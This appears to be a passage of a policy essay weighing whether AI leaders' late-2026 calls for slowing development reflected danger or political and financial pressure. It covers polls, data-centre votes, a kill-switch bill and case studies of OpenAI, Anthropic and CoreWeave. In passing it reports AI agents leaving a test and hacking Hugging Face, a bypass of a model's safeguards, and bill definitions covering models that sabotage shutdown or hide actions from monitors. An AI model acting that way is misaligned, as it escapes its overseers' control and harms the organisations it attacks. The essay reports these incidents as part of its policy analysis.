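Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before the heads of AI companies said so. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast.

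The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation linked to the Associated Press, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September, after the companies' calls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% called the pace "about right", according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

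The polls give no sign that a summer of AI hacks had made more people want a slowdown. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody unsure. If Pew's unsure respondents had also picked a side, its figure for "too quickly" would have been between 63% and 79%. AP-NORC's 64% is near the bottom of that range. The surveys differ too much to show that concern had fallen, but a large rise should have been visible.

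Polls from 2025 asked less directly about speed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. That answer combines speed and regulation, and the institute campaigns for both slow development and heavy regulation. A Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in December also found that voters wanted to go slowly. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked only about regulation. The share of adults who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

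CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most preferred slowing AI down to stopping it but also thought the US had to develop it faster than China. Together, these views roughly match Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than America's lead allows.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart over the summer. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. But these are different surveys, and CBS News found two days after Trump's rejection that views of AI didn't closely follow party.

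Politicians also had votes to win. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That could explain why members of both parties were writing AI bills, but not why the companies spoke when they did, because public opinion had been much the same since at least February.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts differ slightly. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally of the whole year's contests, in which limits won 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November.

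Many of these measures were milder than a full ban, although reports often described them all as bans or moratoriums. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, did ban data centres, with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Elsewhere, voters capped the electricity a new centre could use, often at 25 megawatts, or halted approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that bans, for ten years, centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

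Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, count only 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That total is less than 0.3% of the turnout in each of the previous two midterms, which both drew more than 100 million voters. These voters also lived in places where somebody had cared enough to get the question onto the ballot. Still, the result fits national opinion. The New Republic cites an August survey in which 75% of people opposed data centres in their own communities.

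The reasons people gave had little to do with the capabilities of AI models. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that voters almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In Ohio, where voters approved about half of all the measures, a university pollster told FOX 2 Detroit that concern about electricity bills and the grid was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming communities (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

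A resident who objects to higher bills might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built somewhere else, but someone who fears recursive self-improvement would not be. This difference could matter a great deal in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from data centres' energy costs. If such a law removed the main local objection, companies might be able to build faster.

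The local limits could slow frontier development a little by making new computing power scarcer and more expensive. They would hurt companies that still need to find capacity more than those that have already secured it. But opposition had reached this scale before September. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over the previous ten months or so. Part of the rise may have happened because companies were trying to build more data centres.

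### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships. In an NBC exit poll cited by Engadget, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial influence on their choice of candidate for Congress.

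That question doesn't distinguish between the two worries, because a voter angry about her electricity bill and one frightened of superintelligence would both have said yes. Some candidates also combined the issues. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development.

Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from the other party. But Democrats won widely that night, and the count doesn't include moratorium supporters who lost. To see whether the position helped candidates win, we would need to compare these candidates with similar Democrats who didn't take it.

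AP-NORC's poll is better evidence of concern about the technology itself. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation. But keeping AI under control doesn't necessarily mean developing it more slowly, and the best-known bill on the subject would keep it under control without slowing its development.

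### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to a system only if the computing power to develop it cost more than $100 million, and if its developer offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

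After such an incident, the department could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied, though the company could still go to court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the fine would be about 11% of that.

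*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the bill would let the government order a "slow down" of an AI system. Here "slow down" means throttling a model already running, and the bill does not limit how quickly a company may train a better one. Some of its supporters want faster development. Moran said that AI was going to keep advancing "and it should", and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that companies with reliable brakes would release products sooner.

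The bill might not cover the attack that made it famous. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. It may also matter that one of the models involved was unreleased. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so a lawyer could argue that the attack is covered. Congress would be wise to settle this in the bill's text.

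The attack probably didn't inspire the bill either. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in and eight days before OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. The news may have hurried the bill's introduction, and it clearly helped Lieu argue for it. In August, he told CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill this year because models were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

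Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu hopes to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. On 16 September the Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill. The request failed after Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the bill might cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

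The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to pacing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is an emergency power, so it would not limit the speed of a company that avoided such a risk.

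### The White House

The Trump administration wanted fast AI development, but in June it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

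After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected any general slowdown. He said America was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way", according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar news article with the same title as the employees' statement. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. On 14 September he questioned why any industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them.

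The administration also had aims other than beating China. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the model involved. Even so, a government that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to have approved the sales.

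On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang signed, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
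2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, governments might one day turn its steps into law. Hindustan Times reports that Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign the accord.

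None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or sets a point at which it must stop. Huang and Zuckerberg could therefore sign without changing their minds about a slowdown. Fixing the problems auditors find might take time, which is the mild kind of slowing Altman had described. But the accord, as quoted by IANS, makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei had argued that companies needed to slow down together. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated that whoever won the race would win everything and that there would probably be no second place.

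Trump's position had barely changed by December. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he still encouraged the industry to police itself and resisted anything that might hold it back.

### Beijing's answer

China's government rejected the September calls almost as quickly as Trump did. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Beijing also said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Guo had an obvious reason to take offence. The state newspapers Global Times and China Daily complained more specifically that the plan would curb China's development and that China was invited to join only after the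 rules had been written.

Trump feared that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing feared that Amodei's plan would hold China back. Both fears make sense if each government was looking at a different part of the plan, since an American slowdown alone would help China and tighter chip controls alone would hurt it. Guo objected to the hostility but did not object to slower development itself.

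A hotline for AI incidents requires much less of two rival governments than a shared limit on the speed of AI development. One government could use it to warn the other that a swarm of AI agents had escaped, before anyone mistook the agents for a deliberate attack. Neither side would have to reveal how capable its models were or train them more slowly. Such cooperation makes a fast race somewhat safer, but it isn't evidence that either government wants to end the race.

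### Which pressures came first

| When | What happened | Which way it pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to June 2026 | Majorities wanted slower or more regulated AI, and local groups blocked data centres | Slower |
| June | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models | Slower, briefly |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act | More control |
| *28 July* | *AI employees published their statement* | |
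| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence | A permanent stop |
| *12 September* | *Amodei published his essay* | |
| 14 September | Trump rejected a slowdown | Faster |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the accord | More control |
| 3 November | Voters limited data centres and elected a Democratic Congress | Slower building, more regulation |
| *30 November* | *Amodei proposed five principles for a law* | |

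The June order is the best evidence for the political explanation. It showed Anthropic that even a government opposed to regulation could suddenly block the use of its newest models. A company in that position might well prefer a law with known thresholds. But the order concerned who could use finished models, and it lasted less than a month, so it gave Anthropic a better reason to want predictable rules than slower training.

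By 12 September, companies had little reason to expect Congress to force them to slow down soon. The House had one working week left before breaking until after the election, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The plan from Sanders and Casar would have stopped the companies' most ambitious work, but it had far too little support to become law. Sanders formally unveiled the bill on 23 September with a proposal for a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

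A company could have been looking further ahead, to the midterms, in which the president's party usually loses seats. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Even after their large win, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The companies could expect hearings, investigations and tougher state laws, which are unpleasant but wouldn't by themselves slow frontier AI development.

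Some political pressure worked against a slowdown. When Amodei called for one, he contradicted a president whose officials had restricted his company's products three months earlier. Musk agreed with Amodei in public but spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, Capital B reports. Much of that money may have had nothing to do with AI's pace, but the spending was at odds with his support for a slowdown.

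The companies also influenced politicians. WLRN reported on 16 September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and AI leaders' calls for a slowdown had put pressure on lawmakers to respond. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Companies that only wanted to calm the public would have been unwise to say that their technology might be moving too fast to control.

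Politics explains the accord much better than it explains Amodei's essay. A company that wants to satisfy critics without giving up much can be expected to offer small, visible and voluntary steps, and the accord consists of such steps. Even the companies that opposed a slowdown signed it. Amodei asked for more than the White House wanted, and by November he wanted government to have the power to halt a training run, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't grant.

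The election may well have affected when he proposed that law. He published his five principles 27 days after the Democrats' victory, when lawmakers were already writing bills. Trahan, for example, was revising the Frontier Act to require audits of recursive self-improvement, so a detailed proposal from Anthropic had a better chance of shaping legislation than in September. The victory can't explain the delay in pre-training that he announced in the same essay, because in October, before the election, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay.

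## Weighing the evidence: three worked cases

Likelihood ratios can help to judge which pressure mattered most in a particular case, but they work differently in each of the three cases here. The cases are OpenAI's delay of its stock market listing, Anthropic's statement calling for pacing while it prepared its own listing, and an apparent cut in spending by the data-centre company CoreWeave, which stopped one kind of borrowing.

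The probabilities below are illustrative judgements, not measurements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. Each calculation appears twice, the second time with a sceptic's numbers.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called a listing ill-advised "given everything happening with safety", and said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy.

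But people inside the company had given a different reason in June. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) summarises a New York Times report based on accounts from three people involved in the discussions. OpenAI had planned to list in the second half of 2026. Its advisers offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less, and he called anything below a trillion a "nonstarter". Investors had valued the company at $852 billion earlier in the year, so its valuation had to rise 17% to reach $1 trillion.

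The advisers had reason to be nervous. *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that shares in newly listed SpaceX lost nearly a quarter of their value in three trading days. OpenAI itself had lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion.

OpenAI's statement that month supports neither account very well. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had not decided when to list and might take a while because some things were "likely easier as a private company". These could have included safety work or almost anything else.

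In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) adds that she left open an earlier date if "our business continues to inflect". She spoke after the attack on Hugging Face, but the condition she gave for listing sooner was business performance.

The attack happened in July, so it can't have caused OpenAI to lean towards 2027 in June, though it could have settled the decision later. Danger counts as the main reason if OpenAI would probably have listed in 2026 without the summer's alarm, and valuation counts as the main reason if it would probably have done so had its bankers expected investors to value it at $1 trillion. The table gives the probability of each piece of evidence, first if danger was the main reason and then if valuation was.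 Both calculations start from even odds.

| Evidence (illustrative probabilities) | First estimate: danger, valuation | Ratio | Sceptic: danger, valuation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In June, insiders said OpenAI might wait because of its valuation | 10%, 60% | 1/6 | 20%, 40% | 1/2 |
| In August, Friar tied an earlier listing to business growth | 20%, 40% | 1/2 | 30%, 30% | 1 |
| In September, Altman gave safety as the reason | 90%, 60% | 1.5 | 80%, 40% | 2 |
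| **Odds of danger against valuation** | | **1 to 8** | | **1 to 1** |
| **Probability that danger was the main reason** | | **11%** | | **50%** |

The June report gets the most extreme ratio because it came before the alarm. If OpenAI had been on course to list in 2026 until its agents attacked another company, insiders would probably not have been describing a delay a month earlier. Altman's explanation gets a ratio close to 1 because safety was in the news all that week, which made it a good reason to give even if he was waiting for a better price.

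The sceptic in this case trusts Altman more. She points out that a leaning in June was not a decision, that a finance chief will talk about finance whatever the reason for a delay, and that Altman could simply have repeated that OpenAI was in no hurry. With her numbers, the evidence cancels out and her estimate doesn't change.

The result depends mostly on the June report. Without it, the first estimate for danger would be 43% instead of 11%. The report is easy to count more than once because The Straits Times, The Decoder and Financial Express all repeated the New York Times' account. A reader who treated all four articles as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1/6 four times, reducing them by a factor of 1,296 based on the same three anonymous people. Friar's remark is better corroboration because it came from a named executive, but it confirms the date more than the reason.

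Both accounts may be true, because they explain slightly different things. Valuation can explain why OpenAI would probably wait until 2027, and danger can explain why Altman ruled out listing sooner. He still had a choice in September, since Anthropic had filed only shortly before OpenAI and listed on 19 November, in what its bankers considered the last practical week of the year. But if OpenAI had only a 15% chance of listing in 2026 after Friar's remarks, that chance was all he gave up. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) puts the safety explanation in its headline, and readers could easily conclude that it accounted for the whole delay.

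Delaying a listing slows AI development only if the company needs the money. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, and in October it was moving quickly to get new commitments from private investors. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. If it gets that price, the obstacle its insiders described in June will be much smaller. A quick listing after that, with no sign that safety work had caught up, would support the valuation account. If OpenAI kept waiting while investors were eager to buy, Altman's account would be much more plausible.

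### Anthropic's call for pacing before its listing

Amodei didn't put off his company's listing. When he published his September essay, Anthropic was planning to start marketing its shares in mid-October, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026). It sold 980 million shares on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing.

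The call for pacing could have put that sale at risk. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from recently released models, so a promise to improve them more slowly might have frightened buyers. The call could also have helped the sale by making the products seem powerful and the company trustworthy. The table shows investors' valuations of Anthropic before and after the essay. The estimates for October and early November come from The Paypers, and the rest come from press reports of the listing.

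| When | Value of Anthropic | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | A private funding round |
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | Amodei's essay, about three weeks before |
| Later in October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | A company briefing on its finances |
| After 5 November | $1.2–1.3 trillion | A one-day fall of 6.4% in the Nasdaq 100 |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | Anthropic set its price at $83 a share |
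| 19 November, at the close | About $1.75 trillion | The first day of trading |

The last two figures include shares that Anthropic owes to staff and others. The closing value was about $1.27 trillion if only the shares that existed on 19 November are counted. Press reports of the same day differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because some include the owed shares and others don't.

The essay evidently did not put buyers off, since three weeks after it appeared some thought Anthropic was worth twice its May value. Their valuations fell after they saw the accounts and again after the market dropped. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but it ended up charging more. Orders came to about six times the number of shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above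 IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the stock closed at $97.17.

None of this shows that the call helped. Revenue for the first nine months had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion in a year, which could by itself explain buyers' interest. The later fall doesn't show that the call did harm, either. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's shares were trading well below $83 on 25 November, but other AI shares were also falling that day. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had not made the call.

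The outcome also can't show Amodei's motive, because he didn't know it in September. Suppose he thought the essay had a 10% chance of cutting Anthropic's value by a tenth and a 20% chance of raising it by a twentieth. The expected effect would be zero. Slightly different guesses would make the essay a sacrifice or an advertisement, and only Amodei knows what he guessed. The risk to the company was limited either way, since it held about $131 billion in the summer. Head Topics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO* reports that the company's computing commitments for the following year came to $70 billion, but predicts that Anthropic would have run through its cash quickly without the sale.

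The company's actions around the listing are more useful evidence. Some of this evidence fits a wish to hold back rivals as well as it fits danger, so the calculation needs at least three candidate explanations. The result for each column in the table is its starting weight multiplied by the probabilities below it, divided by the sum of these products for all three columns.

| Evidence (illustrative probabilities) | Danger | Selling shares | Holding back rivals |
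|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The prospectus promoted speed and treated pacing mostly as a task for the whole industry | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Anthropic delayed a training run and told investors in October | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Amodei asked for stricter limits after the sale | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| **First estimate** | **64%** | **7%** | **29%** |

The prospectus's emphasis on speed counts against the idea that Anthropic called for pacing to sell shares. The prospectus also contained warnings, but these barely change the odds that it did, because companies have to list the risks of their business in a prospectus. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told buyers not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", and The Paypers reports that the company warned of AI advancing faster than people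 could oversee it.

The same idea explains Amodei's conduct after the sale less well. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic had indicated this would probably be its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future, so from 19 November it had less need to please buyers. Eleven days later, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators stop his company from training a model. Some pressure remained because staff and early investors still wanted a high share price, so the table puts the chance of such a request at 30% if the original aim was to sell shares.

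On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the pledge in full. The table omits the pledge because he would probably have said much the same whatever his motive. It may still matter later, since shareholders who bought after hearing it will find it harder to object to a delay.

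A sceptic about Amodei would start by giving each commercial motive twice as much weight as danger. The sceptic would also expect a company with something to sell to behave much more like a sincere one than was assumed in the first estimate.

| Sceptic's numbers (illustrative) | Danger | Selling shares | Holding back rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prospectus | 40% | 40% | 50% |
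| Delayed training run | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Stricter limits after the sale | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| **Sceptic's estimate** | **25%** | **30%** | **45%** |

The starting weights make the largest difference. If the first estimate used the sceptic's weights and kept its own probabilities, the figure for danger would fall from 64% to 47%. Changing only the probabilities for the delayed training run would lower it to 52%. More facts about the listing would therefore do little to settle this disagreement, which is mostly about how far to trust the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Adding political pressure as a fourth possible cause would lower all the figures.

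The delayed run is also easy to count twice. Anthropic told investors about a delay in October, and Amodei publicly announced one on 30 November, apparently of the same run. Counting it twice would raise the probability of danger from 64% to 78% in the first estimate, so the table includes only the proposed limits as new evidence after the sale. The table also omits the essay's date, because the essay came soon after the attack on Hugging Face and shortly before the listing, and each side can cite that timing as evidence.

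### CoreWeave's retreat from unsecured debt

In June CoreWeave, whose customers include OpenAI and Meta, sold bonds that paid investors 9.675% a year. CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reports that by mid-October the price of those bonds had fallen so far that a new buyer could expect 15%. CoreWeave would have had to offer roughly that much to sell similar bonds again. On 10 November its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that "at current yields" the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through its parent company before the end of 2027.

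CoreWeave had only changed how it meant to pay for what it was building, though people who had been expecting a slowdown could easily take this for one. On the same day, it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion because it expected to deliver computing power to customers sooner, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular property if a borrower fails, so they charge risky borrowers more interest. CoreWeave instead borrowed through a separate entity, which pledged chips that Meta had contracted to use. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* explains that lenders see such debt as safer because Meta's payments cover the interest. 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* adds that CoreWeave completed the loan in early December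 at $4.35 billion, after investors offered more than $10 billion.

Agrawal had estimated that such a loan would cost 7% to 7.5%, or a little over $0.3 billion a year on $4.35 billion. One of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds was yielding about 16.7% when the company began selling the loan. At that rate, the same amount would have cost about $0.73 billion a year. The difference of about $0.4 billion a year is roughly twice the company's operating profit for the whole third quarter, which was $207 million. Interest was already costing CoreWeave $846 million a quarter, so the higher rate was probably reason enough to stop issuing unsecured debt.

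CoreWeave gave no safety reason, and nothing suggests it had one. A better rival explanation is that it expected pacing to reduce its customers' need for computing power and was quietly preparing for that. The table compares this explanation with the cost of borrowing.

| Evidence (illustrative probabilities) | First estimate: borrowing cost, expected slump | Ratio | Sceptic: borrowing cost, expected slump | Ratio |
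|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | 1 to 1 | | 1 to 2 |
| CoreWeave limited its refusal to "current yields" | 90%, 30% | 3 | 90%, 60% | 1.5 |
| It raised its spending forecast and took secured loans | 60%, 10% | 6 | 60%, 30% | 2 |
| It launched a $3 billion debt sale five days after Amodei's essay | 60%, 40% | 1.5 | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| **Odds of borrowing cost against slump** | | **27 to 1** | | **1.5 to 1** |
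| **Probability that borrowing cost was the main reason** | | **96%** | | **60%** |

The sceptic has an answer to each item. No executive would admit to expecting a slump, and "current yields" is a convenient phrase. CoreWeave had probably committed to most of its 2026 spending before September. The debt sale, which KSL's *CoreWeave launches $3 billion convertible debt sale* reported on 17 September, must have taken some preparation. A company that feared a slump might also borrow quickly while it still could. Even so, she ends up thinking borrowing costs are the more likely explanation.

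The first estimate depends most on the assumption that a company expecting a slump would not have raised its spending forecast. If the raised forecast were neutral evidence, the estimate would fall from 96% to 82%. Orders for 2027 would be better evidence than spending in 2026, but CoreWeave has said less about them. Its estimate that it would need under $5 billion of new money at the parent company covers only contracts it has already signed, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*.

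CoreWeave's order book is weaker evidence against a slump than it looks, because customers signed most of the new commitments well before Amodei's essay. Contracted future revenue rose from about $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, but CNA's *Why CoreWeave is in the crosshairs of the AI scare* reports that more than $25 billion of new commitments arrived early in that quarter. Agrawal has more recently claimed that customers are renewing contracts for older chips at prices 30% to 50% higher. That would be better evidence if he hadn't been trying to reassure investors when he said it.

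Double counting is a risk here too. The chief executive and the finance chief both said in November that CoreWeave wouldn't issue unsecured debt at current yields, and Agrawal repeated it when the new loan went on sale. All three statements describe one policy, which should be counted once however many press reports repeat it.

Pacing could also have raised CoreWeave's borrowing costs indirectly, if the September calls had made investors expect less demand for chips and therefore want more interest. The dates give this little support, because the bonds fell in October, a month after the essay, when the large cloud companies' results suggested delayed projects and slower growth in spending. The investors CNA quoted talked about CoreWeave's debts and the risk that its chips would become obsolete.

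### Statements, delays and spending cuts

Statements about safety were weak evidence in these cases, because both chief executives could have made them for other reasons. Altman's explanation for his delay changed the odds by a factor of only 1.5 in the first estimate, and Amodei's pledge on listing day was too weak to include. The two companies' other actions changed the odds much more.

A company can give up a great deal by delaying, but how much depends on what it would otherwise have done. OpenAI had probably abandoned a 2026 listing before Altman ruled it out. How much Anthropic gave up by delaying its training run is less certain, because outsiders can't check the original date.

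A real cut in spending would be harder to fake, since it would show up in a company's accounts and its suppliers' orders. It would still be poor evidence of caution if the company was short of money. If CoreWeave had cut its building programme while its bonds yielded 16%, its borrowing costs would have been enough to explain the cut. The same cut would be stronger evidence from a company that could borrow cheaply and had customers waiting. If such a company would cut its spending 40% of the time when it was seriously worried about danger and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio would be 8, higher than any single ratio in favour of danger in the cases above.

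### A checklist for the next announcement

1. **What will the company do less of?** Look for a fall in training, internal use, releases or building, compared with a stated date or amount. CoreWeave only changed lenders.
2. **When did it decide?** Search for earlier plans and statements. A reason that arose in July can't explain a decision made in June.
3. **What would it have done otherwise?** A company gives up little by cancelling something it was unlikely to do.
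4. **What does it cost, and who pays?** Compare the cost with what the company gains if people believe it.
5. **Would another motive have led to the same act?** If so, the act is weak evidence for either. Name the other motive, because "not safety" is too vague to test.
6. **How many independent sources are there?** Trace every article back to the person or document it relies on, and count each of those once.
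7. **Which number matters most?** Change each estimate in turn. If one change reverses the answer, look for evidence on that point first.
8. **What should happen when the pressure eases?** Write down a prediction for each explanation now, with a date on which to check it.
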